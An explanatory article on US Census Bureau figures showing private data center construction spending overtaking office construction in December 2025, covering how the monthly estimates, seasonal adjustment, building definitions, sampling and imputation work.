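# US data center construction spending overtakes office construction

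## What was reported, and the terms needed to read it

According to the first official estimates, builders in the United States did about $3.57 billion of work on data centers in December 2025, compared with $3.49 billion on ordinary office buildings. Data centers had never led before in the monthly records, which go back to 2014. Both figures cover only privately owned buildings.

A data center is a building that houses computers instead of people. The computers store, process and transmit digital information for other companies, for the public and, increasingly, for artificial intelligence. Many data centers are windowless concrete boxes filled with electrical substations, industrial cooling systems and racks of servers (the computers themselves) joined by miles of fiber-optic cable. A data center is designed to run almost without a break, so it needs backup electrical systems that an office,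 which can get through a short power cut, would never have. The largest sites hold ten or more buildings on a thousand acres.

The U.S. Census Bureau published the estimates on 27 February 2026, along with a press release giving the headline totals, *Monthly Construction Spending, December 2025* (2026). They came out later than usual because a six-week government shutdown had put the agency behind. It was still catching up and released the November and December figures together, according to KPMG's *Slight blip up in construction* (2026).

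The press release doesn't show the crossover because its tables combine data centers, ordinary offices and bank buildings in a single line for private offices, which was $7.27 billion in December. NAIOP, an association of commercial property developers, has warned that this line "can hide more than it reveals". The separate figures for data centers and ordinary offices are in the Census Bureau's historical data files. They are consistent with the published line, since $3.57 billion and $3.49 billion add up to $7.06 billion, leaving about $0.2 billion for bank buildings and other items.

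On the day of the release, KPMG noted that data center construction had hit another record while other kinds of office building kept losing ground. On 2 March the trade publication Construction Owners quoted the economic analyst Joseph Politano as saying that data centers were starting to eclipse all other office buildings. The news reached a wide public only on 16 March, when Bloomberg ran a story that appears on its legal news site as *Data Centers Overtake Offices in US Construction-Spending Shift* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). Advisor Perspectives (2026), a site for financial advisers, republished the full text.

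Bloomberg described the $3.57 billion and $3.49 billion figures as "preliminary estimates". Other outlets soon dropped that qualification. Business Report's *How the data center boom is reshaping commercial real estate* repeated both numbers and attributed them only to federal data. On 19 March, Building Design+Construction's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* (2026) gave "roughly $3.5B for the month", which is too coarse to show the $80 million difference between the two figures.

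The estimates were preliminary, and the lead was only $80 million, a little over 2 percent of the office figure. The U.S. Census Bureau revises every month's estimate as late reports and corrections come in, and it warns in the notes to its release that a trend in a specific category of construction can take as long as eight months to establish. A one-month lead of this size is therefore weak evidence on its own. The lead was believable because data center spending had been climbing for years while spending on ordinary offices had been falling.

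### Value put in place

News reports use "spending" as a slightly loose term for what the U.S. Census Bureau officially calls the value of construction put in place. The Bureau's *Construction Spending* defines this as the value of construction installed or erected at the site during a given period. It includes materials, labor, a share of equipment rental costs, and the contractor's profit. It also includes architects' and engineers' fees, the owner's overheads on the project, and interest and taxes due during construction. It excludes land and the racks and servers that go into a finished data center.

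To get a month's total, the agency adds up the work done that month on every project under way, regardless of when the project started or when the owner paid the contractor.

Take a small office building that costs $900,000, on which work starts in November 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Construction Length of Total Time Statistics Methodology* gives the typical pace for private nonresidential projects of about this size, based on those completed in 2016 and 2017. Builders put 21.6 percent of the value in place in the month they started and 24.3 percent in the month after. At that pace the building would add:

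- $194,400 to the figure for November
- $218,700 to the figure for December
- the remaining $486,900 to the figures for the months that follow, until the work is finished

Only the $218,700 counts toward December 2025, even if the owner signed the contract in the summer and doesn't pay the December bill until February.

A big data center works the same way, only over a much longer time. In February 2026 Turner Construction, one of the largest American builders, announced that it would be among the contractors on a $10 billion data center for Meta in Indiana. The project will add to construction spending month by month as the work is done; the announcement itself added nothing.

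This makes the measure slow to rise or fall. The data center work done in December 2025 followed from decisions companies had made earlier, in some cases years earlier. Similarly, if developers stopped starting new offices tomorrow, office spending would continue for a while as crews finished the buildings already under way.

For private offices and data centers, the U.S. Census Bureau asks the owners of a sample of projects how much work was done each month. For some other kinds of construction, it estimates monthly progress indirectly, either from payments made during the period or by spreading a project's total cost over the months according to past patterns. It uses the second method for new single-family houses.

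### Monthly dollars and annual rates

Sherwood News' *America is officially spending more on building data centers than offices* gave different figures from Bloomberg's, putting data centers at $45 billion and offices at $44 billion. Both sets of figures are the same estimates for the same month, expressed differently.

Bloomberg's two figures are unadjusted monthly figures, the Census Bureau's estimates of the dollar value of work done in December. Sherwood's two are seasonally adjusted annual rates, or annual rates for short. An annual rate is the dollar value of the work builders would do in a year if they kept up the month's pace, with the usual seasonal effects removed.

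Twelve times the December totals of $3.57 billion and $3.49 billion is $42.8 billion and $41.9 billion, each roughly $2 billion below the corresponding annual rate. The difference is the seasonal adjustment. Builders get less done in winter, so the adjustment raises the December total to reflect the pace of a normal month.

The total for all construction shows the effect of seasonal adjustment. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, builders put $202.0 billion of work in place in August 2025 and $163.2 billion in December, a drop of 19 percent. Nearly all of that drop was the ordinary winter slowdown. At seasonally adjusted annual rates, the two months' totals were $2,177.2 billion and $2,168.8 billion, less than half a percent apart.

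How much the adjustment adds depends on the kind of work:

| Type of construction | Work done in December 2025 | Twelve times that | Annual rate | Added by seasonal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data centers | $3.57 billion | $42.8 billion | about $45 billion | about 5% |
| Private general offices | $3.49 billion | $41.9 billion | about $44 billion | about 5% |
| Private office category (both of the above, plus banks and a small remainder) | $7.27 billion | $87.3 billion | $91.2 billion | 5% |
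| Highways and streets | $8.34 billion | $100.0 billion | $142.2 billion | 42% |
| All construction | $163.2 billion | $1,958.0 billion | $2,168.8 billion | 11% |

Road crews did about half as much work in December as in August, so the December figure for highways needs a large correction. The figures for offices and data centers need only a small one, probably because much of that work is indoors once the walls and roof are up.

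According to the methodology pages of the U.S. Census Bureau's *Construction Spending*, a computer program splits the history of each series into four parts: a seasonal pattern, the effect of the number of working days in the month, the underlying trend together with the business cycle, and an irregular remainder. The agency removes the first two to get the seasonally adjusted figure. This removes the effect of an ordinary cold December but not that of a freak storm or a strike, which belongs to the irregular part. The agency re-estimates the seasonal pattern every month as new data arrive, so the annual rate for a past month can change slightly even when the dollar estimate behind it has not.

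Data centers led offices by roughly 2 percent in December whichever pair of figures is used, because the adjustment raises the data center and office figures by about the same proportion. The annual rate is much better for comparing months, because unadjusted spending appears to slump every winter and boom every spring.

The $45 billion figure is an annual rate, not the amount builders spent on data centers in December. It is also more than they spent in all of 2025, at least on these first estimates. Private office construction, which includes data centers, ordinary offices and banks, totaled $89.7 billion for the year, and data center spending was below ordinary office spending for most of that time.

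A third pair of published figures seems to contain a different kind of error. NCCER's *Private Construction Spending Patterns* (2026), a fact sheet from a construction training organization, gives $37.1 billion for data centers and $35.8 billion for offices in December 2025. These match neither the monthly dollars nor the annual rates. The sheet's own chart is in millions of dollars and its scale stops at 7,000 ($7 billion), too low for either figure. Most likely the decimal point is in the wrong place and the true values are $3.71 billion and $3.58 billion. The sheet dates from May, and a revision since February would explain why both are slightly above Bloomberg's.

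None of these figures is adjusted for inflation, so part of any yearly increase in construction spending reflects higher prices for the same work. KPMG reported that the cost of construction inputs other than labor rose 3.4 percent over the year to December, and that labor costs rose 4.3 percent.

### The size of the two categories

Total US construction spending ran at an annual rate of $2,168.8 billion in December 2025. Data centers and general offices each made up about 2 percent of that. Construction Owners called the data center figure sizable for a young sector but modest compared with construction as a whole.

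In the U.S. Census Bureau release, spending on private housing, including improvements to existing homes, ran at $916.2 billion a year, about twenty times as much as on data centers. Spending was also higher on factories ($201.4 billion), private power projects ($143.9 billion) and private health care buildings ($52.6 billion). Data center spending was nearly twice the $23.3 billion annual rate for hotels and other lodging.

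Total construction spending was nearly flat. The December rate was 0.3 percent above November's and 0.4 percent below that of December 2024, and both changes were too small for the Census Bureau to say with confidence whether spending had risen or fallen. Data center and office construction, the two categories that changed places, were both fairly small parts of the total.

The gap soon widened. By October 2026, construction spending was running at an annual rate of $105.2 billion for data centers and $45.9 billion for offices, according to Peck (2026) in *Data center boom stays red-hot*. Revisions have also moved the crossover to April 2025 in the series that Peck charted.

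In March 2026, the month of the Bloomberg story, CNBC also reported a surge in purchases of carbon credits by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air or removed from it. Sim's *Big Tech Invests in Carbon Credits as AI Emissions Rise* links the data CNBC used to the growth of AI and the data centers that run it.

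## What the Census Bureau counts as a data center, an office and construction

The comparison between data centers and offices depends on how the U.S. Census Bureau distinguishes them and which costs it counts as construction. The official rules are on one web page, the Bureau's *Definitions of Construction*.

### Data centers, offices and banks

The Bureau counts as a data center any building that contains "the hardware needed for storing, processing, and transmitting digital information". The definition covers buildings of any size, whatever their computers are used for. Our World in Data's *Monthly spending on data center construction in the United States* (2026), a chart of the same series, notes that data centers run streaming services and cloud storage as well as AI. AI data centers are therefore only part of the spending in the series.

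The Bureau classifies construction as public or private based on who owns the project while it is being built. If a federal agency builds its own data center, the work counts as public and isn't included in the $3.57 billion, but if a private developer builds one and later rents it to the agency, the work counts as private.

The Census Bureau defines general offices as "administration buildings, computer centers, office buildings, and professional buildings". Most people would take a computer center and a data center to be the same thing, and the Bureau doesn't explain the difference. The phrase is probably left over from when data centers had no category of their own. The notes to the Bureau's regional tables, *Selected Private Nonresidential Construction Put in Place*, use the same wording but divide offices only into general and financial, with no entry for data centers. If some projects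 are still counted as computer centers, the Bureau slightly overstates office spending and understates data center spending. It doesn't publish a separate figure for computer centers, so outsiders can't check.

The third group, financial, covers banks, credit unions, and savings and loans. In *Data Centers Are Eating the Office Category*, Poleg subtracts all three groups from the private office category, which leaves a small remainder that includes the offices of film, television and radio companies. In December 2025, spending on banks and this remainder together exceeded the data centers' lead, so the date when data centers overtook offices depends partly on whether banks count as offices.

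Many people who work at desks do so in buildings that the Bureau puts somewhere else entirely:

| Building | Where its construction counts |
|---|---|
| A manufacturer's headquarters, away from its factories | General office |
| The same manufacturer's offices at a factory site | Manufacturing |
| Doctors' and dentists' offices | Health care |
| A college's administration building | Educational |
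| A telephone company's distribution building | Communication |
| A bank branch | Financial, within the private office category |

The U.S. Census Bureau gives each project a single code for its type of construction, according to its methodology pages. A server room in a new office tower would presumably count as office construction, and desks and meeting rooms in a data center would count as data center construction. A corporate campus with both kinds of building could be counted under one type or split between the two, depending on whether the Bureau records it as one project or several.

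The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025), which calculates gross domestic product, defines data centers similarly, as structures that house servers, storage devices, networking equipment and related systems. It began showing them separately in its investment figures in September 2025 but still classifies them as office structures. It adjusts the two for inflation differently, using a price index for new office buildings for ordinary offices and an average of the indexes for industrial buildings and warehouses for data centers.

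### How the office total hid data centers until July 2024

For years the Census Bureau published data centers only as part of the private office total. *Monthly Construction Spending, April 2024* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2024), dated 3 June, was the last release to do so. It reported private office construction at an annual rate of $86.0 billion, up 4.4 percent from a year earlier. Because that total included data centers, the increase could mislead readers into thinking that developers were building more offices.

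The Bureau announced in the same release that, starting with the figures for May 2024, it would publish monthly and annual estimates for data centers going back to January 2014.

The Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association for construction companies, had been asking for separate data center figures for years, according to an article its chief economist, Ken Simonson, wrote for NAIOP. When the new series came out on 1 July 2024, the Associated General Contractors of America (2024) reported that private office spending, including data centers, had fallen 1.7 percent over the year to May. Within that total, data center construction had risen 69.0 percent, while spending on what Simonson called "actual private offices" had fallen 18.5 percent.

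The dollar amounts show how the two movements canceled out. Simonson put data centers at $27 billion of the $82 billion total for May 2024, at annual rates, or 33 percent. Working backward from the percentage changes gives approximate figures for the year before:

| Annual rate | May 2023 | May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | $16 billion | $27 billion | up $11 billion |
| All other private offices, including banks | $67 billion | $55 billion | down $12 billion |
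| Private office category | $83 billion | $82 billion | down $1 billion |

The change from a 4.4 percent rise in one release to a 1.7 percent fall in the next is probably due more to the annual revision, published the same day as the new series, than to construction activity in May.

If the Census Bureau had not published data center spending separately, the December 2025 crossover would have been hidden within a single figure for private office construction, which would have looked fairly steady throughout.

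### What counts as construction

The Census Bureau applies the same rules to every kind of building. It counts the walls and roof, site preparation, parking lots, outdoor lighting and utility connections. It also counts plumbing, heating, electrical work, elevators, central air-conditioning and emergency backup power. Value put in place includes labor, materials, design fees, the contractor's profit, interest and taxes.

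The Bureau leaves out:

- land
- maintenance and repairs
- furniture and movable equipment
- machinery and special equipment that fit a building for a particular use, including, by name, "racks or servers in data centers"

The last exclusion is a general rule, and the Bureau's other examples are pews in churches, X-ray machines in hospitals, lockers in schools and steam tables in restaurants. For statistical purposes, a data center is therefore a finished building even without its computers.

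The Bureau counts renovation as well as new construction, including additions, alterations, conversions and major replacements, such as a complete new heating system. Some of the $3.49 billion for general offices in December 2025 may therefore have gone into refitting old buildings. The data center figure likewise includes spending on converting a warehouse into a data center, but not on replacing servers in an existing data center.

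The owner of each project has to separate the cost of the building from the cost of its contents. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Construction Progress Reporting Survey* (2018), the form for private projects, has one box for the total construction cost, a second for design fees and overheads, and a third for "all other capital expenditures", such as machinery, furniture and office equipment. Each month the owner reports progress only on the first, and the Bureau scales up the result to allow for the second. Servers belong in the third, which the monthly figure excludes.

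### Why "shell" is the wrong word

The data center figure includes wiring, cooling and backup power, which cost far more than the walls and roof. But news reports often describe it as the cost of an empty structure. The news site Axios wrote that the figures for July 2026 cover only warehouse-like structures "often referred to as shells", and Building Design+Construction wrote in March that the data account for "only structural construction". Both were right that the figure excludes servers.

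How much more is clear from Turner & Townsend's *Data Center Construction Cost Index 2025-2026* (2025), a consultancy's comparison of building costs in 52 markets. ConstructConnect's *Data Center Construction Input Costs Rise Significantly* gives the index's breakdown of construction costs, which leaves out the computers:

| Part of the construction cost | Share |
|---|---|
| Electrical systems | 48–54% |
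| Mechanical systems, including cooling | 22–33% |
| Core and shell | 9–14% |
| General contractor's fees | about 10% |

If the work done in December 2025 had followed these proportions, only $320 million to $500 million of the $3.57 billion would have gone into cores and shells. The true amount could be higher or lower. Crews put up the structure before they fit it out, so cores and shells would take a larger share in a month when many projects were just starting.

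The Bureau doesn't mention liquid cooling, which newer data centers often use for their chips. In factories, it counts the pipes and platforms that support production machinery as construction but excludes the machinery itself. By analogy, the pipes that carry coolant around a data center would count as construction, while the cooling parts attached to the chips would be excluded along with the servers.

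### Power plants and substations

The Bureau has a separate "power" category for gas, coal and nuclear plants, wind and solar farms, transmission lines, transformers and electrical substations, which convert electricity from one voltage to another. When a utility builds a plant or substation to supply a new data center, the work counts as power construction, even if the data center is the only reason for building it. The Bureau bases its estimates for regulated utilities on their yearly capital spending, and surveys the individual projects of unregulated power companies.

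It is less clear how the Census Bureau counts power equipment on the data center's own land. Almost every large AI data center needs a substation nearby, according to *Methodology*, in which the research group Epoch AI explains how it tracks data centers using satellite images and permits. Some also have their own power plants. The group's satellite images show substations and natural gas turbines beside the computer buildings at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle and OpenAI are developing.

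There are good reasons to count a substation like this as part of the data center. On its survey form, the Bureau tells owners to include utility connections and any fixed auxiliary structures they build within the property lines, and each project gets only one code. But the Bureau also lists substations by name under power, and it might well use that category if a utility owned the substation or its records listed the work as a separate project.

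Gas turbines are even harder to classify. Emergency backup power counts as construction, but the 2018 form lists generators and computer systems as production machinery that owners should leave out, in a passage that appears to be about industrial buildings. An owner who installs turbines to run a data center around the clock could reasonably classify them as either construction or machinery. If the owner treats them as machinery, their cost won't appear in construction spending.

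The Census Bureau counts a power plant on a college campus as educational construction, and all buildings and structures at a factory site as manufacturing. Its data center entry has no equivalent wording. The data center figure leaves out an on-site power plant if the Bureau codes it as power or the owner omits it as machinery. It's hard to know how much money is involved, but the likely errors mostly lower the figure, so it probably somewhat understates the total that companies spend building on data center sites.

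### The cost of a large AI data center, divided up

As of December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. A gigawatt is roughly the electricity use of a million American homes. Servers and networking equipment account for $26 billion of the cost, and the other $12 billion covers the building and its systems, the land, and utility works such as substations.

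Dividing the $12 billion in the proportions from Turner & Townsend's index gives a rough picture of what the Census Bureau would count at a one-gigawatt site:

| Part of the site | Approximate cost | In the data center construction figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking equipment | $26 billion | No |
| Electrical systems | $5.8–6.5 billion | Yes |
| Mechanical systems, including cooling | $2.6–4.0 billion | Yes |
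| Core and shell | $1.1–1.7 billion | Yes |
| General contractor's fees | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Land | part of the $12 billion | No |
| Substations and other utility works | part of the $12 billion | Unclear |

The four construction lines are all slightly too high because the $12 billion divided among them also covers land and utility works. The construction figure would therefore include a little less than $12 billion, or somewhat under a third of the total cost, and leave out at least $26 billion. The core and shell alone would be about 3 or 4 percent of the total.

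This estimate assumes typical servers and prices, but costs vary considerably from site to site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave an earlier, higher estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, split in almost the same proportions, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Axios put construction's share lower, at roughly 20 percent of the full cost.

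The building's share also shrinks over time, because servers wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings. In a separate model of yearly costs, Epoch AI counts 24 percent of the servers' price as a cost each year, compared with 13 percent of the facility's price. Both percentages include the cost of capital as well as wear. At those rates, the $26 billion of equipment costs about $6.2 billion a year and the other $12 billion adds about $1.6 billion, so the building accounts for only a fifth of the yearly capital cost. Replacement servers don't enter the construction figure either.

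Even so, a single site of this size is large enough to noticeably raise the national total. The data centers that Epoch AI was tracking in late 2025 took, or were projected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power capacity. If $12 billion of work were spread evenly over two years, it would come to $500 million a month, or about one-seventh of the work done on all private data centers in the country in December 2025.

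Construction spending is much smaller than the capital expenditure that technology companies report, mainly because it excludes equipment such as AI chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). At October's annual rate of $105.2 billion, builders in the United States would do about $26 billion of data center work in a quarter, less than a quarter of Nvidia's revenue. The comparison is rough because Nvidia sells its chips worldwide and earns about 7 percent of its revenue outside data centers, but its revenue also excludes what data center owners spend on competitors' chips.

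## How the monthly estimate is made

The Census Bureau asks the owners of a sample of construction projects how much work was done each month, estimates the answer for owners who don't reply, and scales up the result to cover projects outside the sample. For example, it would have to estimate the monthly work done on a hypothetical $1 billion data center in the sample that was started in December 2024 and whose owner never replied.

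### The list and the sample

To find new projects, the U.S. Census Bureau first buys a list from Dodge Data & Analytics (2018), a company that tracks construction across the country and has supplied the list for many years. The list covers projects worth $75,000 or more, according to the Bureau's methodology pages. The Bureau adds a few projects that it finds in areas where builders don't need permits.

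About 7,400 private projects are newly eligible each month, and the Bureau picks roughly 690 of them. The chance of being picked depends on the type of building and on the value that Dodge gives for it. For private offices the rates are:

| Value on Dodge's list | Projects sampled | Projects each one stands for |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million or more | all | 1 |
| $10 million to $99.999 million | 1 in 2 | 2 |
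| $5 million to $9.999 million | 1 in 4 | 4 |
| $750,000 to $4.999 million | 1 in 8 | 8 |
| $250,000 to $749,000 | 1 in 33 | 33 |
| $75,000 to $249,000 | 1 in 53 | 53 |

The Bureau gives no separate sampling rates for data centers, so the office rates presumably apply. At those rates, any very large data center, including the $1 billion one, is certain to be in the sample, while a small office refit has about a 2 percent chance.

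Until January 2023, the Census Bureau included every project of $10 million or more in its survey. It raised the threshold to $100 million to reduce its workload, according to *Construction Progress Reporting Surveys*, its 2024 filing to the White House budget office, which must approve government surveys. The change cut the number of projects added to the survey by about 540 a month. It had little effect on the coverage of large data centers, but the estimate for mid-sized data centers and offices is now based on half as many projects.

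### Asking the owner

In the first month, the U.S. Census Bureau mails the owner a form requesting the start date, the expected completion date, the total construction cost, and the value of the work done in each month so far. After that, the owner reports only the value of each new month's work, which the Bureau estimates takes ten minutes. This figure includes any money the owner is holding back from contractors until the job is finished.

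Collection starts on the first day of the following month and lasts about three weeks. If a mailed form isn't back by the 15th, staff start calling. Owners can also report online, and since 2020 the Bureau has used automated calls to remind more than 3,000 of them each month. A project stays in the survey until construction is complete, so the owner of a large data center may get these requests for years.

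Replying is voluntary. After three months without contact, the Bureau classifies the project as a permanent nonrespondent and estimates every later month itself. When an owner refuses to report monthly progress, staff still try to get the total cost and the start and completion dates, which improve the estimates.

In its 2024 filing, the Census Bureau reported that owners had refused to take part for about 44 percent of all sampled projects, public and private. Some of these owners had already refused for an earlier project, and the Bureau no longer sends them monthly forms. Refusals could matter a good deal for data centers because a handful of companies own many of the largest sites, and one company's refusal could leave the Bureau estimating the progress of a whole series of them.

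### Filling in for an owner who doesn't reply

Filling in a missing value is called imputation. For the $1 billion data center, the Bureau has to impute three things in turn.

1. **The start date.** The Bureau takes another project of similar type and size whose owner did report a start date, and copies the gap between that date and the date on which the project entered the sample. If the data center entered the sample in January 2025 and the other project had started a month before it was sampled, the Bureau sets the data center's start at December 2024.
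2. **The total cost.** The Bureau starts with Dodge's value and corrects it using similar projects completed in the past year. If those projects cost what Dodge had listed, on average, the data center's cost stays at $1 billion. If they cost 10 percent more, it becomes $1.1 billion.
3. **The work done in the month.** The Bureau multiplies the total cost by the share of their own cost that reporting projects of similar size and age put in place that month.

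The third step produces the number that enters the December estimate. Suppose that the reporting projects of similar size that started about a year earlier have a combined cost of $20 billion, including $1 billion for a few that are already finished. If their owners report $920 million of work in December 2025, the share is:

$920 million ÷ $20 billion = 4.6 percent

The Bureau would then enter $46 million of work for the data center. If the owner had given only a start date, the Bureau would have left the finished projects out of the division and entered about $48 million. It presumably includes them when the start date is unknown because the building might itself be finished.

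A share of 4.6 percent is typical for a large project at that age. The Census Bureau has published the pace of work on private nonresidential projects completed in 2024 and 2025, and for those of $100 million or more the busiest months come about a year after the start. Applied to the $1 billion data center, those percentages give:

| Month | Share of cost | Work imputed | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
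| December 2024 (start) | 2.9% | $29 million | $29 million |
| June 2025 | 4.2% | $42 million | $247 million |
| December 2025 | 4.6% | $46 million | $516 million |
| June 2026 | 3.0% | $30 million | $733 million |
| December 2026 | 1.9% | $19 million | $876 million |

The actual shares would differ somewhat, because the Bureau recalculates them from each month's reports. If a cold December slows the projects that report, it also lowers the figure for those that don't.

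The Bureau never lets the monthly share fall below 1 percent, and it treats a project as complete once the monthly figures add up to 101.5 percent of the total cost. At the pace in the table, a project would reach that point about three years after it starts.

The method is weak because it assumes the data center progresses at the pace of an average large project. If the builders work around the clock and finish in 18 months, the estimate will be too low during construction and will then include work on a building that has already opened. If they stop for six months to wait for a power connection, the Bureau will keep adding tens of millions of dollars a month.

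The reporting projects used in the third step don't have to be data centers. The Bureau groups them by age and cost, and doesn't mention building type in its description of this step. The pace for a nonresponding data center therefore comes partly from hospitals, factories and warehouses. Some data centers go up much faster. The fastest that Epoch AI tracks were due to reach a gigawatt of capacity within about a year, when a typical large project is only half built. If such speed is common, imputation understates data center spending during a boom, because unusually many projects are in their early months.

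An error in the cost could have the opposite effect. Companies often announce a single price for a data center and its servers. If Dodge's value for a project included the servers, the Bureau's correction would remove their cost only to the extent that Dodge's values for the similar projects used for comparison had also included servers.

### How much of the estimate is imputed

The U.S. Census Bureau's unit response rate for private nonresidential construction was 17.9 percent in 2025, meaning the Bureau got usable answers for fewer than one in five of the projects it should have heard from. The rate counts projects regardless of their value, so a refit affects it as much as a billion-dollar campus does.

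The imputation rate was 77.8 percent of the estimated dollar value of work. The other 22.2 percent came from what owners reported.

If the imputed share for data centers was average, owners reported about $0.8 billion of the $3.57 billion for December 2025 and the Bureau imputed the other $2.8 billion. The real split could be quite different, but the Bureau doesn't publish response or imputation rates for data centers or offices.

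Public projects have much better data. In 2025 the unit response rate was 56.2 percent for state and local construction and 52.0 percent for federal construction, and imputation supplied less than 40 percent of the value in both.

The private figures have also been getting worse. The Census Bureau reports that in the year to April 2024, the unit response rate for private nonresidential projects was 24 percent after three months of effort. Refusals are the main problem. Among owners who had not refused, the response rate rose from 49 percent in 2020 to 65 percent in 2023–24.

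A high imputation rate is less damaging when the Bureau knows a project's total cost. In 2023–24 it had received total costs for 56 percent of private nonresidential construction by value, about twice the share for which it had monthly reports. For many projects without monthly reports, it therefore had to estimate only the timing of the work. Timing errors matter more in a single month than over a whole year, and the claim that data centers overtook offices in December depended on a single month.

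Nonresponse causes bias if the projects whose owners reply differ from the rest. The Bureau checked for this using data from March 2015 to May 2017. Because the monthly work done was missing for nonrespondents, it compared the value of each project when it entered the sample, which was known for every project. That value was fairly closely correlated with both the final cost and the total work reported.

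The study found that in most categories, projects with responses tended to be larger than those in the sample as a whole, a bias that would push an uncorrected estimate upward. The bias was largest among projects too small to be selected automatically, and in power, health care and religious buildings. Factories had the opposite bias. Projects of $10 million or more had a smaller share of their value covered by reports than other projects did.

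In its summary, the Bureau says its imputation methods would "ideally" eliminate the bias. They probably remove part of it, because they compare projects of similar cost. But the study tested whether responding projects were larger, not whether builders completed them faster, and speed is the more likely source of bias for data centers. The study also predates the boom and the separate data center series, so it is weak evidence about the December 2025 figures.

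The Bureau has been looking for ways to depend less on replies. One idea in the 2024 filing is to stop asking for monthly progress and spread each project's total cost over its life according to past patterns. Another is to use satellite images and machine learning to detect new construction and follow it to completion.

### From the sample to a national total

The Bureau multiplies each project's monthly work by a final weight and adds up the results. The formula is:

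Final weight = basic weight × outlier factor × design and overhead factor × duplication factor

It then increases the total for private nonresidential projects by 25 percent to allow for those missing from Dodge's list. The $46 million imputed for the data center changes as follows:

| Step | Why the Bureau does it | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic weight | Each sampled project also stands for similar ones left out of the sample | 1 | $46.0 million |
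| Outlier factor | Stops one unexpectedly large project from distorting the total | 1 | $46.0 million |
| Design and overhead factor | Adds architects' fees and other costs that owners leave out of their monthly reports | 1.08 | $49.7 million |
| Duplication factor | Allows for projects that appear on the lists twice | 0.99 | $49.2 million |
| Addition for missing projects | Allows for projects that are not on Dodge's list | 1.25 | $61.5 million |

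The 1.08 is an invented figure for the example. The Bureau publishes the 0.99 and the 1.25.

A project's basic weight is one divided by its chance of selection. The data center has a basic weight of 1 because the Bureau was certain to pick it. A $200,000 office refit has a basic weight of 53, so if the owner reports $50,000 of work in a month, the Bureau counts it as $2.65 million before the other adjustments.

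The outlier factor applies only to projects that the Bureau was not certain to pick. Suppose Dodge lists an office at $5 million and the owner later reports a cost of $200 million. With a basic weight of 4, that one building would count as $800 million of construction, so the Bureau uses the factor to reduce the building's effect on the estimate.

Sampling error comes from happening to pick one set of projects and not another. A project that is certain to be picked doesn't add to it. The margins of error in the Bureau's releases measure only sampling error, so they can look reassuringly small for a category full of very large projects even if most of the owners never reply.

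### Testing the 25 percent addition

The 25 percent comes from a study in which the Bureau sampled projects with building permits and checked how many were on Dodge's list. Adding 25 percent is right if the list covers 80 percent of construction by value, since 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25. The Bureau applies this adjustment to all private nonresidential projects, large and small.

It seems unlikely that Dodge overlooks large projects as often as small ones. The best evidence is about public construction. Nguyen and Myers, in *Measuring and Adjusting for Frame Undercoverage of the State and Local Value*, asked state and local governments about contracts awarded in the middle of 2004 and looked for them on the list, which then came from McGraw-Hill Construction, as Dodge was called at the time. The list included:

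- 91 percent of the value of contracts of $10 million or more
- 84 percent for those from $750,000 to just under $10 million
- 54 percent for those from $75,000 to just under $750,000

They reported that two earlier studies of the Bureau's lists had also found better coverage of large projects.

Nguyen and Myers still decided against using a different adjustment for each size. They and the list's supplier had worked harder to find matches for the large projects and had more information about them, which biased the comparison. Contract values also sometimes differed greatly from the values on the list, for instance when one covered a whole project and the other only part of it. Their study did not cover private buildings, and it was done twenty years before the data centers were built. But the difference between 91 and 54 percent is large, and extra effort in matching probably doesn't explain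 all of it.

Without the 25 percent, the data center figure for December 2025 would have been about $2.86 billion. The correct figure depends on how much data center construction was on Dodge's list:

| Share on the list, by value | Correct addition | Data center work in December 2025 | Overstatement in the published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | $2.86 billion | $0.71 billion |
| 91% | 10% | $3.14 billion | $0.43 billion |
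| 80% | 25% | $3.57 billion | none |

The possible error is several times larger than data centers' $80 million lead. If adding 25 percent was right for offices, the correct addition for data centers had to be at least 22 percent for them to stay ahead. If the list covered more than about 82 percent of data center construction, the correct addition was smaller than that, and offices still led in December on the first estimates.

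The office figure may also be too high, because Dodge is unlikely to miss a new office tower. But office construction includes many small refits, which Dodge's list probably misses more often, so the overstatement should be smaller than for data centers. For data centers, though, imputation may assume too slow a pace of spending, which would lower the estimate. Nobody outside the Bureau can work out which effect is larger.

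None of this reverses the lead data centers held over offices in October 2026. Removing the whole addition from data centers' annual rate of $105.2 billion would leave about $84 billion, still far above the $45.9 billion for offices. The addition also doesn't affect percentage growth, because the Bureau uses the same 25 percent every month.

The U.S. Census Bureau warns that the amount it adds for projects missing from its list may introduce a bias, because that amount is based on data from a fixed period and doesn't reflect later changes in the share of projects missing. The Bureau has not published a separate coverage figure for data centers.

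For factories, the Bureau corrects the level of spending using a separate survey of companies' capital expenditure. It makes no such correction for offices or data centers, but it once compared the two sources. According to its 2002 paper *A Comparison of the Value of Construction Put in Place Series*, companies' reports implied $43.2 billion of private office construction in 1998, compared with $42.2 billion in the construction spending series.

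That is a close match, but the other comparisons were less favorable. The two sources differed by more than 50 percent on hotels. A different survey, of construction firms, put private office work in 1997 at $47.6 billion, 39 percent above the $34.3 billion in the spending series, partly because the two surveys classified buildings differently. A check on 1990s office buildings also can't show whether the adjustments suit 2020s data centers.

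### Seasonal adjustment

Up to this point the estimate is in unadjusted dollars for one month. To get the annual rate, the Bureau divides it by a seasonal factor and multiplies by twelve. The factor is the ratio of the normal level of work for that month to the level in an average month.

For the private office category in December 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau's figures of $7.27 billion of work and an annual rate of $91.2 billion imply a seasonal factor of about 0.956. This means builders normally do 4 or 5 percent less of this work in December than in an average month. They normally do more in September, so the adjustment lowers that month's figure. The Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) gives $12.818 billion of work and an annual rate of $145.6 billion, implying a factor of about 1.056.

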